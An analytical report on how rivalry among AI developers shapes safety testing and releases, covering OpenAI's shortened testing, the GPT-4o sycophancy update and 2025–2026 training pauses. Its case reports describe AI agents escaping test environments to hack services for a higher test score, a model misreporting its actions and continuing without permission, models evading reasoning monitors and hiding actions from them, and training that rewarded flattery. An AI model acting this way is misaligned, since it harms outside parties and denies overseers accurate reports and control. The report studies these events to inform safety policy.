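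There was also a loss of safety. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, although it maintained that detecting sophisticated misuse required storing data. Even now, Anthropic depends on the customer to investigate an alert. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, but less well when the customer's own staff are responsible for the misuse and the customer does not want to discover it.

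### Where a careful developer still loses

Filters against a few well-defined dangers now add so little overhead that dropping them would hardly help a developer compete. The same appears true of automated checks on a programming agent's actions, judging by Anthropic's willingness to accept their overhead.

These low costs apply to large developers. Testing Anthropic's final weapons filter alone took more than 1,700 hours of testers' time, and a small company would have to spread a similar expense over far fewer customers. Companies that run open-weight models can avoid the expense by leaving out such filters.

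Keeping a model's reasoning readable still puts a developer at a disadvantage, because the known ways to do this use more computing power, take longer or give up some capability. OpenAI says that monitoring everything an agent does is also expensive, but it gives no figure, so outsiders cannot judge whether competition is likely to lead the company to monitor less.

Data retention uses little computing power, and its commercial cost depends mainly on what other developers do. Anthropic's rule became more costly when OpenAI offered customers an alternative, even though the rule hadn't changed. If every developer had to retain data for 30 days, some banks and law firms would still object, but they couldn't avoid the rule by switching to another leading developer.

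## Case reports: releases and product changes made under pressure from rivals

The main drawback of pre-deployment testing for a developer is the time it takes, and most of what outsiders know about that time comes from reports on individual releases. These case reports can show how pressure from a rival leads to less testing or a worse product, but not how often this happens, because journalists rarely hear from satisfied employees or report that a company has extended its testing. The reports also don't establish what the company would have done without the rival.

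The cases below come mainly from OpenAI in 2025 because it ran the most popular chatbot, which drew more attention from journalists, and because it published an unusually frank account of one of its mistakes. This doesn't mean that OpenAI was more careless than its competitors.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved in the work described the testing as less thorough and short of resources, and said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

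These claims about time, resources and motive come largely from people the newspaper didn't name. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI under his own name, but he had already left the company, so he didn't witness the testing of o3.

Former staff objected that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, confirms that this happened with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It received an earlier checkpoint one week before the release.

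The other documented complaint concerns fine-tuning. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models on, for example, biological data, to find out how dangerous a determined person could make them. This requires custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested only older, less capable models this way. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

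OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning. It reported in its system card for o3 that its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found that the model didn't reach the "High" danger level in any of the three categories the company tracks.

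### What a week of testing can miss

The value of that result depends on how likely the tests were to find a danger if there was one. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangers only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Suppose testers need two months on average to discover a certain ability, and are equally likely to discover it on any day until they do. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is then

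$$1 - e^{-t/60}$$

This gives a 95% chance after six months but only 11% after a week. If automation makes the testers ten times as fast, their chance after a week is 69%. They would have to work 26 times as fast to reach 95% in a week.

Automation might help with tests that consist of asking a model thousands of questions and marking the answers. It helps less when testers have to work out how to get the best from a new model, as METR did with o1-preview in 2024. To test whether a model can carry out long tasks, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets the model run programs and use the results. Small improvements to the scaffold raised o1-preview's performance considerably, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable. METR had about ten days and couldn't confidently say how capable the model might be with better preparation.

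The table puts METR's access periods beside the figures from the Financial Times.

| Model | Released | Who did the testing | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers in general | Six months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | About ten days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | April 2025 | Testers in general | Days |
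| GPT-5 and later models, to autumn 2026 | From August 2025 | METR, for some of them | Unclear |

The table suggests that testing periods became much shorter between 2023 and spring 2025, but it doesn't show precisely how much. GPT-4's six months cover the whole testing effort, and individual outside groups may have had access for only part of that time. METR's figures cover only its own access, which may have been shorter or longer than other organisations'. Whether testing periods have kept shrinking since then is unverified.

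Outside testers may also learn more in the same number of days if a developer shows them more. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR called its work on GPT-5 "a big step forward". An automated review of the model's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, METR again relied on the model's reasoning and on OpenAI's assertions. This gives testers deeper access than a week with the model alone, but it works only if the reasoning stays readable and the developer's answers are true.

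METR's results have also come out sooner. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of GPT-4o dated August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI launched the model, and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, the day of its launch. A report published on launch day can inform customers, but the findings could have influenced the decision to launch only if the developer saw them early enough to act on them.

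The timing fits the claim that rivalry shortened the tests. OpenAI tested GPT-4 when no competitor had anything as good, and it tested o3 when several did. But by 2025 OpenAI was also releasing models much more often, and even a monopolist would probably not test each model for half a year if it had a new one every few months. Testers could also reuse methods they had developed for GPT-4. The evidence that OpenAI hurried because of its rivals, rather than these other factors, comes from people whose names and positions we don't know. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many weeks of testing were cut because of competition.

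A launch date set in advance, whatever the reason for choosing it, would also leave less time for safety tests if training overran. Windows Central mentions a 2024 report that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before the safety tests. None of these accounts links the shorter testing of o3 to any particular harm.

### How approval produces flattery

Eight days after releasing o3, OpenAI began sending users an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. More seriously, the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

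According to OpenAI's post-mortem, such a fault can arise without anyone intending it. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes several answers to a request. A set of reward signals scores each answer, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

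Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. Experts give the candid answer the higher score for quality, but more users approve of the flattery. In this made-up example, the total reward is a weighted average of the two scores:

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward with 80% weight on quality | Reward with 60% weight on quality |
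|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

When quality has 80% of the weight, training makes the model more candid. At 60%, training makes it more flattering, although the answers are the same and quality still has the larger weight. The difference in reward is small, but training repeats adjustments like this many times, so the model's manner can change a lot.

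OpenAI believes something similar happened in April, when several changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The changes included the user feedback, newer training data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

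### Why the tests favoured the update

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, including those of behaviour, and the results looked good overall. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the experts' impression and launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

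An A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval of its answers, and the test also measured approval. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and testing. The test also reported averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, and even if an update made all 70 worse, overall satisfaction would hardly change.

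A dedicated test for sycophancy could have settled the disagreement, but OpenAI had none in its release process. The company already knew about the danger. Fortune pointed out at the time that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already told the chatbot not to flatter people.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, describes the same decision using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

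The two accounts differ over what the experts had noticed. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy in HH before the launch. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because in the employees' account, managers knew of the risk and accepted it for the sake of a more popular product, rather than missing it as OpenAI describes.

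### A partial withdrawal

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the update was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. The most vocal users had complained from the start, and OpenAI corrected the fault within days. Askell and colleagues hoped that markets would encourage safety in this way.

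But OpenAI went back only as far as GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An older version would have been less flattering, but OpenAI would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. In its post-mortem, OpenAI describes the restored version as having "more balanced responses" and doesn't mention this choice. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI accepted some continuing flattery to keep its performance gains.

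Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Most of this harm can't have come from HH, because most users had it for only a few days and, in at least one of the fatal cases, the conversations about suicide had begun in March. Some doctors think a model that agrees with everything can worsen delusions, but OpenAI and others say it isn't clear whether these people would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

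OpenAI promised to add the missing tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, also mentioned changes to training and to the chatbot's standing instructions. Under these changes, a manager could still overrule an uneasy expert, but would now have to do so formally.

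No source links the April update to a particular move by a rival. OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more often, but a monopolist selling subscriptions would want that too. The evidence for competitive pressure is indirect and comes from the development of GPT-4o. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI's reliance on user feedback had significantly raised the number of daily ChatGPT users.

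*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reposts a longer text of their article, describes the method. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained its models on the users' choices. People who worked on GPT-4o said that early versions trained heavily this way did little better on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously in the Arena did far better than they had expected. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them. A public ranking against rivals therefore encouraged the method that later went wrong, as one would expect from El and Zou's experiment with simulated audiences.

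### When the safer model is less popular

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less agreeable than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-safety group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Despite the safety improvement, many users were angry about the change and found the new model cold. Some said they had lost a friend. Altman then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

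In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange", an internal alert used to focus staff on an urgent problem. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

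This is stronger evidence about competition than anything known about the April update, because a senior manager named rivals as the reason and a safer model as part of the problem. But it comes from employees' descriptions of an internal message that OpenAI hasn't published. According to the article that Low reposted, OpenAI had also declared a code orange in the spring to address sycophancy, so the company used the same kind of alert for safety as for growth.

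OpenAI kept its safety improvements, and in October it said that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of its rules on mental health. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also took account of demand for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. A chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with a delusion, so warmth and safety may be compatible. But the people most attached to an agreeable chatbot may also be those it harms most. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst social and mental outcomes on average. The study doesn't show whether heavy use caused the problems or whether lonely people used the chatbot more.

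### The code reds at Google and OpenAI

A company under pressure can also move staff and chips openly by declaring an emergency. Google declared a "code red" in 2022, when ChatGPT's success caught it unprepared. In 2023, it merged its two main AI research groups and put Demis Hassabis in charge. That December, its Gemini model matched OpenAI's on a series of benchmarks.

In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of black Vikings and Nazis, and that spring Google's AI recommended glue as a pizza topping. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) traces the image problem to an attempt to prevent offensive pictures. Google had therefore done some safety work, but more testing would probably have revealed that this safeguard was producing absurd results. Google may have released the product too soon because of OpenAI, but that is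 a guess.

Three years later, the positions had reversed. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which scored well above OpenAI's models on the Arena. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT was still larger, with more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website had begun to fall. On 1 December, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff.

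SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) summarises reports by journalists who obtained the memo or spoke to people who had seen it. It quotes Altman as saying that "we are at a critical time for ChatGPT". He wanted ChatGPT to answer faster, work more reliably and adapt more to each user. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing unnamed people and The Information, adds that he told staff to delay work on advertising and AI agents. OpenAI also planned to put aside its video generator, Sora, for eight weeks.

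OpenAI's executives confirmed the main points on the record. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, said the company had put more resources into ChatGPT and had decided what could wait. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared code reds before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Kahn and colleagues report that these responded to threats including DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Rivalry is therefore a well-supported cause of this decision. The emergency began two weeks after a competitor's release, and both the leaked memo and the company's public statements describe a change of priorities.

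To make the change, Altman set aside advertising, which was one of the ways OpenAI hoped to break even by 2030. The Wall Street Journal also describes a long dispute between product managers, who wanted more resources for ChatGPT, and researchers working towards artificial general intelligence. In its account, Altman sided with the product managers. An OpenAI spokeswoman said there was no conflict between the two aims.

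If the reporters are right, competition for customers led OpenAI to temporarily shift effort from the long-term research that most race models describe to speed and reliability, because it needed to keep its users and the income from them.

### The release of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Search Engine Journal reports that Altman said in the memo that a new reasoning model was due the following week. A launch was therefore close before the code red began, and the timing alone doesn't show that Gemini 3 rushed it.

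Simo told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that selected business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished or nearly finished it before Altman sent his memo. OpenAI therefore can't have built GPT-5.2 in response to the code red, though it may still have chosen the launch date in response to Gemini 3.

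People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that executives had overruled some employees who asked for a later launch. According to the text that Low reposted, these employees wanted more time to improve the model. The article doesn't say that they were worried about safety. Extra weeks would also have allowed more safety testing, but it is unknown whether OpenAI would have used them for that.

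None of the accounts shows that OpenAI moved safety researchers or their chips to ChatGPT, or that it shortened the testing of GPT-5.2. The projects Altman is known to have delayed were commercial. Delaying AI agents may have reduced risk for a while, since an agent that can spend money or change files can cause harm in more ways than a chatbot can. Citing OpenAI's own tests, Simo said that GPT-5.2 improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including self-harm and emotional reliance. She also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures.

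METR's list of evaluations has no entry for GPT-5.2, or for any other model between November 2025 and June 2026. This is only weak evidence of haste, because METR evaluates only some releases and other outside testers may have examined GPT-5.2.

The memo's most worrying instruction was to improve OpenAI's models through "better use of user signals". Altman called this the company's first priority and gave reaching the top of the Arena as an example. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had used the same kind of signal in the update that made its model flatter users. Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst effects. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback couldn't have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

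Those checks may well be enough, but a developer that trains harder on user preferences to beat a rival in a popularity ranking depends more on its tests for flattery and other side effects. It could cause harm this way without taking any chips or staff from its safety teams, so the harm wouldn't show up in a record of safety spending.

OpenAI's code red may have been out of proportion to the threat from Gemini 3. Altman later indicated that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, and he expected to end the code red in January. The pressure to focus on fewer products continued after that. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun closing side projects, including Sora, after Anthropic had pulled ahead in revenue. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had fallen behind where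 it wanted to be in both products and pretraining.

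## Case reports: developers that paused or withheld models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own training and withheld some models from the public. Their decisions test the common claim that competition is too intense for any developer to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition making this claim, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If the claim is true, a developer that stops should lose customers or fall behind its rivals.

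| When in 2026 | What the developer stopped or withheld | For how long | What it sold meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | Its other Claude models |
| Summer | OpenAI: some late-stage training | Two weeks | All its existing products |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | More than two weeks | All its existing products |
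| Summer | Anthropic: some cyber tests and riskier training | Several weeks | All its existing products |
| Before late October | Anthropic: the start of a new model's training | More than a month | All its existing products |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Its existing products and three new models |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, with a successor 50 days later | GPT-6 Astra and cheaper models |

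### Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. The company restricted access to the model instead of putting it on general sale. It did so before any known harm had occurred, and most of the harm from a general release would have fallen on people who weren't its customers.

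The restriction doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business, since its revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. But the company was already short of chips. If it had sold Mythos widely, it would have had to take chips from customers of its other models, or from research. A company loses less by withholding a product when it can't serve many more customers anyway. By July, Anthropic also had another model, Claude Fable 5, at the top of Artificial Analysis's index.

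According to Axios, the news about Mythos pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models with a preview limited to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. A restriction that applies to both leading developers puts each at less of a competitive disadvantage than a restriction it adopts alone.

### OpenAI's first pause

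In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its tests hadn't caught. In response, OpenAI paused staff access to the model and built new tests.

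After the break-ins, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also stopped running its most capable models on research computers if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could safely restart. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune reports that other research and work on products for customers continued.

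OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give an amount. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so safety researchers had priority for a time. By contrast, members of OpenAI's former superalignment team had earlier complained of being refused chips.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced may take up more training time than the one-off, two-week pause did. Detectors check every token a model produces when it trains or takes tests with tools, and more powerful automated investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used for the work it monitors. If such work took up half of a developer's training budget, monitoring would add 10% to the whole budget, and the same chips would do almost five weeks' less training over a year.

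On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding it. OpenAI released the model 27 days later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not say by how much.

OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from most customers. It also warned that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. The company therefore accepted some loss of usefulness and reliability, which its code red had been meant to improve.

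It is less clear how much safer Astra was. In OpenAI's simulation of the kind of test that had led to the break-ins, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

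### Anthropic's halts and delayed training

Four of Anthropic's models had also accessed other organisations' systems without permission, during exercises lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, according to The Indian Express (2026), which also reported the models' access. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises. In a post of 31 August, it said training had been interrupted for several weeks.

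In mid-August, Anthropic said a broader pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Thieves could use a stolen model without any safeguards, so better security protects the public. It also protects Anthropic, because a competitor might get hold of the model. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a developer will make sacrifices for other people's safety.

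Anthropic warned investors that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position. Its financial accounts up to September can't show whether this delay weakened its position, because any lost sales would come after the new model's release.

The cost to Anthropic of enforcing its rules on customers is easier to estimate. Anthropic says 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce this revenue.

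### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, Mint reports. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause an activity within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could show it was a false alarm. Either OpenAI didn't treat this alert as top priority or it missed its own deadline by about two hours.

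OpenAI then stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, along with internal work in which those models used tools. It restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the internet. The attempts exposed several unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies' software relies on. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and barred the models from the internet before training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these repairs also help people outside OpenAI.

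OpenAI's safeguards may not have been enough. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs.

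### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and didn't always report its actions accurately. It performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

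*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The trade-off here was between persistence and obedience. Customers want an agent that keeps working when a task gets difficult, but such an agent is also more likely to go beyond what the user has allowed. OpenAI could probably have sold GPT-6.1 Astra on its persistence, so it gave up a competitive advantage by holding the model back.

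However, customers would have noticed these faults. A company that gives an agent access to its files will be angry if the agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold such a model even if it cared only about its own customers. It released the earlier Astra, which posed a danger to outsiders, with limits on its cyber abilities rather than withholding it.

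### What rivals and customers did

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. When Astra came out on 3 September, it competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Chinese companies were also launching models, according to Nikkei's September count.

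OpenAI also kept releasing models during the pause. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the pace of releases as "breakneck". OpenAI launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the first days of the pause and GPT-6.1 Sol two days before it ended. A developer can stop training and still release models it has already finished.

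Release dates don't show whether rivals used the pauses to get ahead in training. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint can make the others slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Outsiders can't check which happened in these cases because they can't see how fast rivals were training.

There is no sign that customers left Anthropic in large numbers. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from more than 950 the year before. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, after allowing for those who had spent less or left. But these are annual figures, so a few bad weeks could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, when customers could also choose Astra and disliked Anthropic's data retention rule.

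OpenAI has no comparable public accounts, and OpenRouter's figures are little help because customers there were already moving to cheap Chinese models. In any case, OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave over an 11-day training pause, since it didn't take away anything they were using.

### How OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised almost the same intelligence as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price per token. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reported that the two models scored the same on one test of complex programming. OpenAI still recommended Astra for especially difficult scientific research.

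GPT-6.1 Sol can't have been a response to the cancellation, because OpenAI must have prepared the launch beforehand. But it did respond to customers, who Sam Altman said had wanted Astra to be faster and cheaper. On the same day, OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, a service that produces up to 300 tokens a second in OpenAI's programming tool, and a $500-a-month plan that includes it. OpenAI had therefore temporarily stopped competing with its most capable model but was still competing hard on speed and price.

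OpenAI released more models after training resumed. It published safety reports for updated versions of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and for GPT-6.1 Terra, in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic was due to start trading on the stock market, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

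Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than originally planned, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had taken about as long to replace its leading models in 2024 and 2025, so it kept to its usual pace despite cancelling a release.

GPT-6.2 Astra still had some of the faults that had worried OpenAI. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported its work. The problem may be much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have been less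 willing to cancel a second launch.

### How much restraint they could afford

At least one developer has paused for a few weeks and remained competitive. OpenAI stopped some training twice and cancelled a launch, and two months later it had a model level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. It was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, according to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*.

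But the two companies gave up very little. They kept selling their existing models throughout, and most of the interruptions lasted between 11 days and a little over a month. OpenAI also continued to expand. In *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter about the first pause, it announced that it had joined a project in Ohio to build about eight gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

A short pause may also do little to slow progress. According to *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical essay on the website LessWrong, GPT-6.1 already existed soon after Astra's release, and OpenAI could do most of the training for such a model within a week. If so, a two-week pause gives everyone else only a little more time to prepare for each new model, and the developer can soon start training the next one.

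A developer's own staff can still use an unreleased model to write code and do research, so withholding a release may cost the developer less than it seems, though it also does less for safety. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't automatically make it safe, Business Today reported in November. Anthropic also said it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost.

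Several of the pauses arguably came only after harm. Both of OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's suspension of tests followed incidents in which models had accessed systems they shouldn't have. But Anthropic restricted Mythos before any known harm, and OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. OpenAI was under close scrutiny by then, which would have made a bad launch more damaging than usual.

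The two leading developers also held back during the same few months, so neither fell far behind the other. A stricter test would be one developer withholding its best model for more than seven weeks, the time a leading model typically stays on top, while its rival carried on as normal.

OpenAI came closest to this, with 50 days between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had trailed OpenAI on Epoch's index, according to Mowshowitz, but had caught up by November. OpenAI may have lost its lead because it cancelled the model, or Anthropic may have caught up anyway, despite its own delays.

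## Written policies and insiders' accounts of competitive pressure

Anthropic said it might hold back a model even at a commercial cost, but it didn't say when. The leading developers have published more specific policies on when they will withhold a model or add safeguards, and several of these policies make the decision depend on what competitors do.

### Clauses about competitors

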